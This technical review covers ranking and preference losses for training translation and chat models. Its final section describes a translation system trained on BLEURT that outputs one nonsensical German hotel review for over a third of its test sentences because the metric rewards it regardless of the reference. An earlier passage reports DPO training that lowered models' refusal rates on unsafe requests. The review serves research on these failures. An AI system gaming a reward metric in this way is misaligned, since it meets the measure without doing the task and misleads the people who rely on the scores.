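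Training can also stop too soon. With α = 0.5, the required gap between D and E is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. D starts 0.05 ahead of E and the gap grows by 0.10 per update, so after four updates it is 0.45 and the loss is zero. D, at −0.70, still ranks fourth. This hardly matters while A ranks first, since A is nearly as good as D. But if A were missing from the set, the updates to D and E would be the same, so training would still stop after four updates, with B as the output at a reward of 0.10.

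A general condition follows if the two scores move by equal amounts. Let g be the best-reward candidate's initial lead over the worst, and d its initial distance below the top. While it climbs by d, the worst candidate falls by d, so the gap between them grows to g + 2d. The loss carries the best-reward candidate to the top only if

α · (R(Y\*) − R(Y⁻)) > g + 2d

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85. The reward difference is also 0.85, so α has to exceed 1. Even α = 1.2 would be too small if E had started at −1.60, because the loss would again reach zero after four updates with D in fourth place. A generator that already ranks its worst translation far below the others learns little from this loss.

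### Lowering a candidate that is both probable and bad

Older research on translation describes another way to choose the competitor. *Structured Ramp Loss Minimization for Machine Translation* (Gimpel and Smith, 2012) analyses the losses used to train statistical translation systems, which score a translation by a weighted sum of features. Some of these losses lower the score of the highest-scored output. The hinge loss, the classical max-margin loss, lowers the score of the output with the highest sum of score and error, where the error might be one minus BLEU. When Edunov and colleagues applied the loss to neural systems, they kept a gap that depends on the reward but chose the competitor by model score alone. That choice causes the weakness in the example.

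When the hinge loss is written with rewards, it lowers the score of the candidate with the largest s(Y) − α · R(Y). For α = 1.2, this value is −0.64 for B, −0.71 for E, −1.03 for C and −1.22 for A. Training lowers B's score twice, then alternates between E and B, and never lowers A's score. D passes A at the ninth update. With α = 0.5, where the contrastive-margin loss stopped early, D still ranks first at the eighth update. The hinge loss can't reach zero before then, because D must outscore every competitor by the margin that the competitor's reward requires. The hinge loss also needs no extra memory, since all the candidates' scores and rewards are already available.

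| Loss | Lowers | Candidates in training pass | D leads from update (α = 1.2) | D leads from update (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | Whichever competitor is on top | 2 | 6, after five changes of leader | 6, after five changes of leader |
| Multi-margin | A, B, C and E together | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Contrastive-margin | E | 2 | 9 | Never |
| Hinge | A probable, bad competitor | 2 | 9 | 8 |

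Gimpel and Smith's preliminary experiments come close to testing this change on its own. Two of their losses raise the score of the same output, which has a high score and a low cost, and differ only in which output they lower. Lowering the highest-scored output gave high BLEU on the tuning data but poor results on new sentences. Lowering an output with a high score and a high cost worked best of all the losses they tried. The resulting algorithm averaged 36.8 BLEU over seven test sets, against 36.6 for each of two standard methods, and found very similar weights from three starting points. These results are encouraging, but Gimpel and Smith give no figures for the rejected loss, and its fault was poor generalisation rather than swings during training.

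Raising the score of the best candidate, the other half of the max-margin update, is also open to question. *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models* (Chiang, 2012) argues against always raising the score of the output that the metric scores highest. One Arabic sentence in the paper literally reads "A piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel,' blocked his throat", but the human translator wrote that a pretzel "became lodged in his throat". A system could reproduce the human's wording only by using wrong translation rules, such as one that translates the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel". Raising that output's score would reinforce the wrong rules.

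Chiang therefore raises the model score of the output with the best combination of model and metric scores, and lowers that of an output with a high model score but a bad metric score. In the five-candidate example, this raises A and lowers B. D would become the target only if α exceeded 8. Chiang also varied how much the metric counted when choosing the target. Heavier weights gave faster progress at first but generally led to lower BLEU at the end. The exception was the lightest weight, which did not do best within the ten passes of training.

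A neural translator has no explicit rules, so this argument applies only in part. But D's advantage over A is only about a tenth of BLEURT's standard deviation on ordinary system translations. A difference that small could easily be metric error, so D may not be worth moving up three places. *Learning Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models from Weak Feedback with Bipolar Ramp Loss* (2019) adapted losses of this family to neural models for two tasks with weak feedback, where the metric alone may be too unreliable to choose a good update direction.

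Chiang searched a compact representation of a vast number of possible translations for the output whose score would be lowered, because the 100 highest-scored translations included nothing nearly as bad. Unlike the older systems, a neural system has no such representation, so its competitor has to come from the N candidates it generated.

### How well the experiments support the diagnosis

Shu and colleagues give little evidence of the max-margin failure. They state that the loss was unstable, but they publish training curves only for contrastive-margin runs, so readers can't see how large the swings were or judge whether a different margin scale would have removed them. They trained the system with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of sentences, and validated it every 20 iterations. Such frequent checks help keep a good version of the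 system before it deteriorates, whichever loss is used.

They also report that ties, which smoothed BLEU often produces, cause instability. If the reference has "rejected", for example, a translation with "declined" and one with "accepted" can get the same score. The loss still needs a best-reward candidate, so the program picks one of the two arbitrarily. If it picks the one with the lower model score, the required gap is zero but the loss is positive, and training pushes the model to swap their order for no gain in reward. The next arbitrary choice may push the order back. If all ten candidates tie, the labels "best" and "worst" are arbitrary.

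Breaking ties in favour of the higher model score would prevent this, because a tied pair would then already be in the required order. Switching to BLEURT, which rarely produces ties, doesn't fix the problem of best candidates that rank low. It may expose that problem more often, because a tiny difference in BLEURT is enough to make a low-ranked candidate the target.

The main counterevidence comes from Edunov and colleagues, who reported no instability with max-margin on smoothed BLEU. Max-margin's final scores varied about as little across runs as those of the other losses.

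Several things may have kept those runs steady. Edunov and colleagues mixed in a token-level loss, rescaled every gradient to a fixed small size, and tuned the margin scale on validation data. They also measured s before the generator's final normalisation, so lowering one word's score does not automatically raise the others. A small standard deviation in final scores also does not rule out swings during training, since researchers can choose a good stopping point. Max-margin can evidently work, and Shu and colleagues' trouble with it may have come from their reward and settings as much as from the loss.

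### GROOT and the contrastive-margin loss on other tasks

The closest thing to a replication uses a different task and tests the remedy, not the failure. In *GROOT*, Hashimoto and Raman (2022) trained systems to mark and label phrases in a text, such as tagging "black & decker" as a brand in a shopping query. The generator, Google's multilingual text model mT5, wrote out the query with the tags inserted. As a baseline, they used Shu and colleagues' approach of contrasting the best and worst of the generator's own candidates, taking five from beam search.

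The reward was a formula that compares the tags with a human's and punishes wrong tags heavily:

R = 4 · (TP − 2 · FP) / (TP + FP) + recall

TP is the number of correct tags, FP is the number of wrong tags, and recall is the share of the human's tags that the system found. A perfect answer scores 5, and a completely wrong one scores −8.

Hashimoto and Raman compared ordinary likelihood training, further training with the best–worst contrast, and further training with their own method, GROOT. The figures below are averages over five runs. "Top" is the reward of the top candidate and "best of five" is the highest reward in the candidate set.

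| Data set | Top: likelihood | Top: best–worst | Top: GROOT | Best of five: likelihood | Best of five: best–worst | Best of five: GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel) | 4.26 | 4.04 | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.38 | 4.79 |
| SNIPS (voice assistant) | 4.07 | 4.06 | 4.23 | 4.83 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| MTOP (voice assistant) | 3.82 | 3.84 | 4.01 | 4.72 | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| MIT-R (restaurants) | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.85 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.61 |
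| CoNLL 2003 (names in news) | 3.59 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 4.65 | 4.35 | 4.80 |
| CoNLL 2000 (phrases in news) | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.50 | 4.84 | 4.75 | 4.87 |

The best–worst contrast improved the top candidate on three data sets and made it worse on the other three, mostly by amounts close to the variation between runs. The best candidate in the set got worse on all six, but the average reward of the five candidates rose on four, for example from −0.52 to 0.50 on MIT-R. One would expect this from a loss that lowers the worst candidate and may stop before it changes the output.

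Training was also not always stable. On ATIS, the average reward of the candidates had a standard deviation of 1.88 across runs, compared with 0.12 after likelihood training.

Hashimoto and Raman attribute the problem to the candidates. After ordinary training, the generator is extremely confident on its own training data. In one case they show, the correct answer has a negative log-likelihood of 0.0003, while the four wrong candidates range from 3.96 to 5.40. The best candidate is already far more likely than the others, so comparing it with the worst can't improve the output.

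GROOT therefore adds a better candidate to the comparison. It takes the best imperfect candidate, Y, and repairs it with a program that replaces wrong labels by the human's or removes them, which gives Y₊. The corrective margin loss then requires the repaired version to lead:

L = max(0, α · (R(Y₊) − R(Y)) − log p(Y₊ | X) + log p(Y | X))

The full method adds a second term of the same form, which requires the human's own answer to rank above Y₊. It also adds a small amount of ordinary likelihood training, and repeats the cycle of generating, repairing and training over several rounds.

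In one example, the generator tags three phrases in a restaurant request. Two tags are right, but the third labels the town of Moorpark as a landmark, which lowers the reward to 0.67. The program removes that tag, raising the reward to 4.67, although none of the generator's five candidates left the town untagged. After training with GROOT, the system's top answer to this request left Moorpark untagged.

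Like max-margin, GROOT often lowers a candidate that is nearly the best. This seems to do little harm when the candidate it raises is a repaired version of the same answer. Lowering the worst candidate or a random one also worked, so which candidate was lowered mattered less here than the quality of the one raised.

However, GROOT was "fairly unstable" when trained without the likelihood loss, and giving that loss a weight of 0.1 generally stabilised it. Together with Edunov and colleagues' results, this suggests that a token-level loss may affect stability as much as the choice of competitor does.

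With a different reward on MTOP, the best–worst contrast did slightly better than GROOT, reaching 0.845 for the top candidate against GROOT's 0.837. The original reward also favoured cautious answers over complete ones. On MIT-R, the share of answers that exactly matched the human's fell from 62% to 58% under GROOT, and to 45% in a variant that left the human's answer out of the margin loss.

The method is hard to transfer to translation, because no simple program can take a flawed translation and return a similar one that BLEURT is sure to score higher. The comparison with Shu and colleagues' work is also loose, since the task, reward and candidate set size all differ. Hashimoto and Raman did not test max-margin.

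### When larger sets make the worst candidate too easy

Making N very large adds no computation to the training pass, which handles only two candidates, but it can hurt results. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained chat models with DPO on the best and worst answers. As the number of samples grew, AlpacaEval results fluctuated or fell for three of the four models. Results for the fourth improved slightly and then declined.

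They then generated 200 answers per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Training a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings showed that the rejected answer should lie about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the very bottom. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a rejected answer at that level with a preferred answer two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual best–worst pair, after correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Pairs whose rewards were too close did much worse. For example, pairing answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 34.6%.

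Best–worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting. The early stopping in the five-candidate example suggests a related explanation, which is that the loss can become small without much change among the good answers.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse the same trade-off theoretically for training reward models in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. As N grows, the learned difference between a better and a worse answer widens, which makes each pair more informative, but the pairs also become more alike. In the limit, every comparison is between the best possible answer and the worst, so the training data contain almost no information about the answers in between.

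Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, sets of two outperformed sets of eight by up to ten percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues found no such reversal with real prompts, where 2,048 pairs from sets of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from sets of two, although the smaller sets needed only half as many generated answers. Comparisons near the top matter even more for a generator that has to put a good answer first than for a reward model, but the theory does not cover generators.

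In practice, Xiao and colleagues choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of only five. Results then improved with more samples, up to a point. It would be easy to do the same with the contrastive-margin loss, but Shu and colleagues' candidate sets may be too small to need it. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of ten candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the worst of 200.

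## When a ranking loss makes good outputs less likely

Training can also fail while the ranking of the candidates improves. Edunov and colleagues saw this when they added the human translation to the candidate set. The generator learned to give nearly every output a low probability and the human translation only a slightly higher one, which ruined the candidates it produced. They therefore trained towards the generator's own best candidate instead.

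This can happen because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a preferred output starts with a log-probability of −10 and a rejected one with −11, and training moves them to −14 and −20. The gap grows from 1 to 6, so a margin loss improves, but the preferred output becomes about 55 times less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so other outputs must have gained what these two lost, and the loss contains no term for them.

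Using the human translation as the target probably makes this worse, because the generator often assigns it a low probability, while its competitors are all outputs the generator readily produces. Lowering the competitors' probabilities is then an easy way to rank the human translation above them. If the target is one of the generator's own candidates, the loss at least raises the probability of something the generator already produces.

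### How one update can lower both outputs

Most research on this problem concerns DPO, whose loss falls as a preferred output Y₁ gains log-probability relative to a rejected output Y₂.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a DPO update lowers the preferred output. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of log p(Y₁ | X) and log p(Y₂ | X), the directions in which a change of parameters raises each one fastest. The update to the parameters is

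Δθ = C · (g₁ − g₂)

where C is a positive number that shrinks as the gap grows. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with the update:

Δ log p(Y₁ | X) ≈ C · (‖g₁‖² − g₁·g₂)

Δ log p(Y₂ | X) ≈ C · (g₁·g₂ − ‖g₂‖²)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖g₁ − g₂‖², which is never negative, so the gap cannot shrink. But the preferred output becomes less likely whenever g₁·g₂ exceeds ‖g₁‖², or equivalently, when the cosine between the gradients exceeds the ratio of their lengths, ‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each output's likelihood depends on the other's gradient.

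For example, suppose the preferred output's gradient has length 1, the rejected output's has length 2, and their cosine is 0.8, so their dot product is 1.6. The preferred output's log-probability then changes in proportion to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the rejected output's in proportion to 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. If the lengths were swapped, both would rise. If the lengths were equal, the preferred output's log-probability couldn't fall, however similar the gradients were.

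Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected output had a larger gradient than the preferred one. This is expected, because an improbable word produces a larger gradient than a probable one. It also suggests that the problem can get worse during training, which makes the rejected output less probable and so increases its gradient.

The same condition applies to the max-margin and contrastive-margin losses while they are above zero, except that each gradient is divided by the length of its output. These losses fall to zero and stop changing the model once the gap between the two outputs is wide enough. DPO's loss never reaches zero, so it can keep lowering the probability of both outputs.

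### Near-identical candidates

Gradients are similar mainly when the outputs share words. Suppose the correct output is "It has a positive sentiment" and the incorrect one is "It has a negative sentiment". The gradients on "It has a" cancel, and the loss makes "positive" more likely and "negative" less likely, as intended. But it also pushes the probability of "sentiment" up in one context and down in a very similar one. If the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. To the extent that both contexts rely on the same parameters, "sentiment" becomes less likely in the correct output too.

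Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. Training made the correct answer more likely when answers were one word long, but less likely when they were phrased like "Positive sentiment". The probability fell further with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". However, the measured gradients did not meet the condition for the two longer phrasings. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small-step approximation. The condition is therefore more useful as a guide to what makes the problem worse than as an exact test.

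The near-identical candidates from beam search should be especially prone to this. None of these experiments used beam candidates, so this is an inference, but the formula supports it. Suppose the preferred output's gradient has length 1, the other output's has length 1.1, and their cosine is 0.99. The preferred output's log-probability then falls by 0.089 while the gap grows by only 0.032. That is a fall of about 2.8 units for each unit of gap, compared with a third of a unit in the earlier example. If the preferred output has the longer gradient, the log-probabilities of both outputs rise instead.

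The nearest evidence from translation is mixed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled translations, ranked them by MBR with BLEURT, and trained on pairs from the ranking. With 32 candidates, pairing the best with the worst gave a BLEURT score of 63.9 on Chinese–English. Pairing each translation with the next in the ranking gave 60.4, hardly better than the score of about 60 before training. But translations with neighbouring scores need not have similar wording. Yang and colleagues also tracked only the gap between the two outputs in a pair, not whether both became less likely.

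Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, supplemented the best–worst pairs with near-tied pairs, each made of the two translations of a sentence with the closest BLEURT scores. Translation quality, also measured by BLEURT, got worse, but the model stayed closer to the original one. If it had lost a lot of probability to unrelated outputs, it would more likely have moved further away. Near-tied pairs may therefore do harm mostly because the metric's preference between them is a poor guide to which translation is better.

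### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the probability of preferred outputs "likelihood displacement" and examined which outputs became more likely instead. In their simplest experiment, a model answered in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained it in the ordinary way to give the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on a single statement. The table gives the preferred word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during DPO, averaged over ten runs.

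| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
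| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, so the largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, did not change the answer's meaning. The harmful cases came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

This can happen because of how the model's last layer scores words. The layer holds a vector for each word, and a word's score is the dot product of that vector with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. Suppose the word vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (4, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 2). The scores then change in proportion to −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" grows, but subtracting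 their vectors cancels most of what they have in common, and in this example the remainder points towards "Yes".

Yuan and colleagues' analysis predicts that the probability of a preferred one-word answer will rise, but their proof assumes that the hidden vector is fixed and only the last layer is trained. The hidden vector moves in this example, so their analysis does not contradict these results.

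For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let H₁ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each word of the preferred output, and H₂ the same sum for the rejected output. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H₁·H₂ − ‖H₁‖²

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients, and takes much less computation. Razin and colleagues sorted two sets of chat data by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the order, and trained a separate model on each group. In UltraFeedback, the larger set, preferred responses became more likely in the groups with low CHES. In the groups with higher CHES they became less likely, and the fall was always larger where CHES was higher.

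Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. This is some evidence against the inference about beam candidates, although two chat responses are rarely as alike as two candidates from the same beam.

The most serious case involved safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. For those pairs, a reward model chose the preferred response. After training, the refusal rate on these requests had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training. Training only on pairs of two refusals was enough to lower the refusal rate.

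Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering wastes data, however, because refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs at all. It keeps them in a staged training schedule and reports better results on UltraFeedback than two methods that add a likelihood term.

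### When displacement does no harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. They think displacement may often be benign in general chat training, since DPO has improved many chat models despite it. It could also be benign in translation, for example if "The committee declined the proposal" loses probability to the equally good "The committee rejected the proposal".

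Some evidence suggests that training on a preference also affects similar outputs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, and hardly affected an unrelated response.

A few words can also account for most of the fall in a response's likelihood. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's training responses. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10. A fall of 10 in one token's log-probability makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model can express the same thing with another word. Im and colleagues think this is why DPO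 can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less likely.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise notes that a fall in the preferred output's probability need not reduce performance as long as the gap holds or grows. But the gap alone is weak evidence of this, because it also grew in the refusal experiment. Performance depends on the quality of the outputs that gain probability. Frozen candidate sets are riskier because they may never include those outputs.

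### Changing the balance between the two outputs

Most remedies change the weight an update gives to raising the preferred output's probability relative to lowering the rejected one's. DPO weights g₁ and g₂ equally. In the example with gradient lengths 1 and 2, the preferred output becomes more likely if the ratio of g₁'s weight to g₂'s is above 1.6, and the rejected output becomes less likely if the ratio is below 2.5. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its length, though they report no experiments with this. Under the small-step approximation, it always makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the example, it gives a ratio of 2.

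Adding a likelihood term, −λ · log p(Y₁ | X), increases the weight on the preferred output. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts with four losses that contain such a term, and the preferred summaries became more likely under all four. This may also explain why BRIO and GROOT depended on their token-level losses.

A more likely preferred response does not guarantee better writing, however. Im and colleagues compared several versions of DPO on UltraFeedback, with these win rates (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

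| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

DPOP adds its penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than it was originally. N-DPO, Im and colleagues' own method, penalises any change in the pair's total probability:

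λ · ( log [ (p̄(Y₁) + p̄(Y₂)) / (p̄₀(Y₁) + p̄₀(Y₂)) ] )²

Here p̄ is the length-normalised probability under the current model, and p̄₀ is the same quantity under the original model. Probability can then move from the rejected response to the preferred one, but the penalty rises if the pair loses a lot of probability to other outputs.

Both methods that directly support the preferred response did worse than plain DPO on all three models. For Mistral, though, the likelihood term gave the best average on general knowledge and reasoning tests. Llama's drop from 18.8% to 4.1% is so large that poor tuning may be partly to blame. Another possible reason is that UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from other models, and a likelihood term teaches Llama to imitate them even where its own answers are better. Edunov and colleagues applied their token-level loss to human translations, which are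 usually worth imitating.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight on the rejected output instead. They multiply its term in the DPO loss by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( s(Y₁) − f · s(Y₂) )

Compared with a DPO step, this changes the preferred output's log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f) · g₁·g₂. The change is an increase whenever the gradients point in broadly the same direction, as they did for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3-8B, but the model usually separates the two outputs less well.

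With f = 0.95, the preferred test responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Lower perplexity means the model assigns a text higher probability, so this confirms that the method makes those responses more likely, but it doesn't show that the model writes better ones. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o marks answers out of ten, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed value beat DPO, though raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 improved the score from 6.88 to 7.04. These gains are small and don't follow f smoothly, so some of them may be noise. In the example with gradient lengths 1 and 2, f would have to be below 0.625 to stop the preferred output from becoming less likely, but values that low did worse than DPO for both models. Raising f to 1.05 soon made Llama's responses unreadable.

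Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that the weight should depend on the pair. Once a rejected response is already very improbable, lowering it further teaches the model little and mostly moves probability around elsewhere. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected term by

gate = σ( 50 · (q − 0.10) )

where q is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is almost 1 at q = 0.3, one half at q = 0.1 and about 0.02 at q = 0.02. They compared it with other methods on Pythia-410M, a small language model, using 5,000 pairs. These are the changes in log-probability:

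| Method | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here. IPO and Cal-DPO, neither of which has a gate, did much better. IPO trains the gap towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely, and Cal-DPO does something similar for the outputs' rewards. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO's loss, because DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both outputs towards zero.

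The results for IPO suggest that much of the damage comes from widening the gap without limit. The max-margin and contrastive-margin losses also stop at a finite gap, so they may lower the probability of good translations much less than DPO does, if the margin is not too large.

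## What happened when translation models were trained on BLEURT

Two groups of researchers trained translation systems on BLEURT and got very different results. Shu and colleagues found that BLEURT scores rose, BLEU scores fell, and human raters slightly preferred the new translations. Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English–German system on a newer version of BLEURT. BLEURT scores rose again, but the system translated more than a third of its test sentences as one of two almost identical German hotel reviews.

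### Higher BLEURT, lower BLEU

Shu and colleagues took ordinarily trained systems for four language pairs, all into English, and trained them further with the contrastive-margin loss. From each run they kept the version with the highest reward on validation data. On Japanese–English, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75.

The BLEURT gain is a tenth of the standard deviation that Shu and colleagues measured across ordinary system translations. Expressing the gain as 31% of the starting score means little because the zero point of this BLEURT version is arbitrary. The drop of eight BLEU points is very large for this kind of training. In Edunov and colleagues' comparison, the best and worst sequence-level loss functions were 0.3 points apart.

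The fall in BLEU could come from harmless paraphrasing or from errors that BLEURT doesn't detect. The score of 20.75 rules out a complete collapse, because text unrelated to the source would score close to zero.

Shu and colleagues examined 40 sentences on which BLEU and BLEURT disagreed. They found the BLEURT-trained system's translation better in 25 cases, similar in 10 and worse in 5. If neither system were better, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000, so BLEURT was probably the more accurate metric for these sentences.

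This is weaker evidence about the system's average quality. When training raises BLEURT and lowers BLEU, BLEURT presumably favours the new translation in most of the sentences where the two metrics disagree. Because the sample included only disagreements, it excluded sentences that got worse according to both metrics.

BLEURT can mislead training through its sensitivity to rare surnames, as in the basketball example. When beam search produces nearly identical candidates, a rare name can determine which one the loss makes more probable and which less, regardless of the quality of the rest of the sentence.

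### Could the human preference be chance?

For the human evaluation, Shu and colleagues used 50 items for each pair of models on each data set, which gives roughly 150 items in total for comparing the BLEURT-trained system with the ordinary one. Three raters judged the translations against the human reference for adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning) and coverage (how much of the content it includes). The BLEURT-trained system won 24% of the adequacy comparisons and lost 22%. For coverage, it won 23% and lost 17%. The rest were ties.

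Shu and colleagues concluded that training on BLEURT improves adequacy and coverage. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, tests that conclusion. With 150 items, the adequacy figures amount to 36 wins and 33 losses. If the two systems were equally good, each of these 69 decided items would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 81% of the time. For coverage, rounding leaves about 34 or 35 wins and 25 or 26 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur between 25% and 37% of the time.

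| Quality | Wins | Losses | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.24 | 0.22 | +0.02 | −0.09 to +0.13 |
| Coverage | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.06 | −0.04 to +0.16 |

Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The three raters judged the same translations, so their 450 judgements are not independent. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence, and even then the coverage result would only reach about the 5% significance level, with adequacy far from it.

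A study would need about 860 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage difference of 0.06, and about 9,000 for a true adequacy difference of 0.02. The evaluation was therefore too small to establish improvements of the size it found. It gives better evidence about harm, because the intervals make it unlikely that raters would prefer the ordinary system by a wide margin, although one language pair could have declined without this showing in the combined figures.

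Small human evaluations are common in this field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rate generated text, with the variation typical of real ratings. A study with three raters and 100 items would often miss a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 judgements per system. The German–English comparisons could reliably detect a difference of 1.9 points out of 100, but the median difference between systems was 0.6.

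The kind of rater matters too. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that crowd workers' ratings of translations correlated poorly with professional translators' detailed marking of errors, and ranked the systems quite differently. Shu and colleagues' raters judged translations against a reference, so they didn't need to know the source language. But BLEURT relies on the same reference, so any mistakes in it can affect both the human test and the metric.

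### One hotel review for many sentences

Yan and colleagues used training to look for faults in the metrics. They took ordinarily trained systems for English–German, English–Chinese and English–Finnish, in both directions, and trained each one further on six metrics separately. They used the risk loss with 12 candidates from beam search and kept the version that scored highest on the metric it was trained on.

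On English–German, BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU on the test set fell from 28.4 after ordinary training to zero. The most frequent output was a clumsy, repetitive hotel review saying that the location was excellent and the staff largely obliging. It contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". The system produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and for another 386 it produced a version that differs only in a capital letter in the middle of one word. Together, they account for 36% of the test set.

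Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because BLEURT scores them highly whatever the reference is. They compared the review with three unrelated references:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "123" | 0.87 |
| "a" | 0.90 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.83 |

Google Research, which publishes BLEURT, says this version's scores run roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for a perfect translation. The review scored close to 1 as a translation of the letter "a".

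A universal translation can outscore real ones because its score doesn't drop on difficult sentences. BLEURT penalises real translations for errors, and often for departing from the reference's wording, but it penalises a hotel review very little for being off-topic. If the reviews average about 0.85 on the test set, and that is 15% higher than the ordinary system's average, the ordinary system averaged about 0.74.

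To measure the repetition, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the outputs:

H = −Σ f(Y) · log₂ f(Y)

Here f(Y) is the share of test sentences for which the system produced exactly the output Y. If all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy H is log₂ 3,003 ≈ 11.55, which is also the entropy of the human translations. The BLEURT-trained system's entropy was 6.58, about the same as that of a system that produced only 96 different sentences, each equally often.

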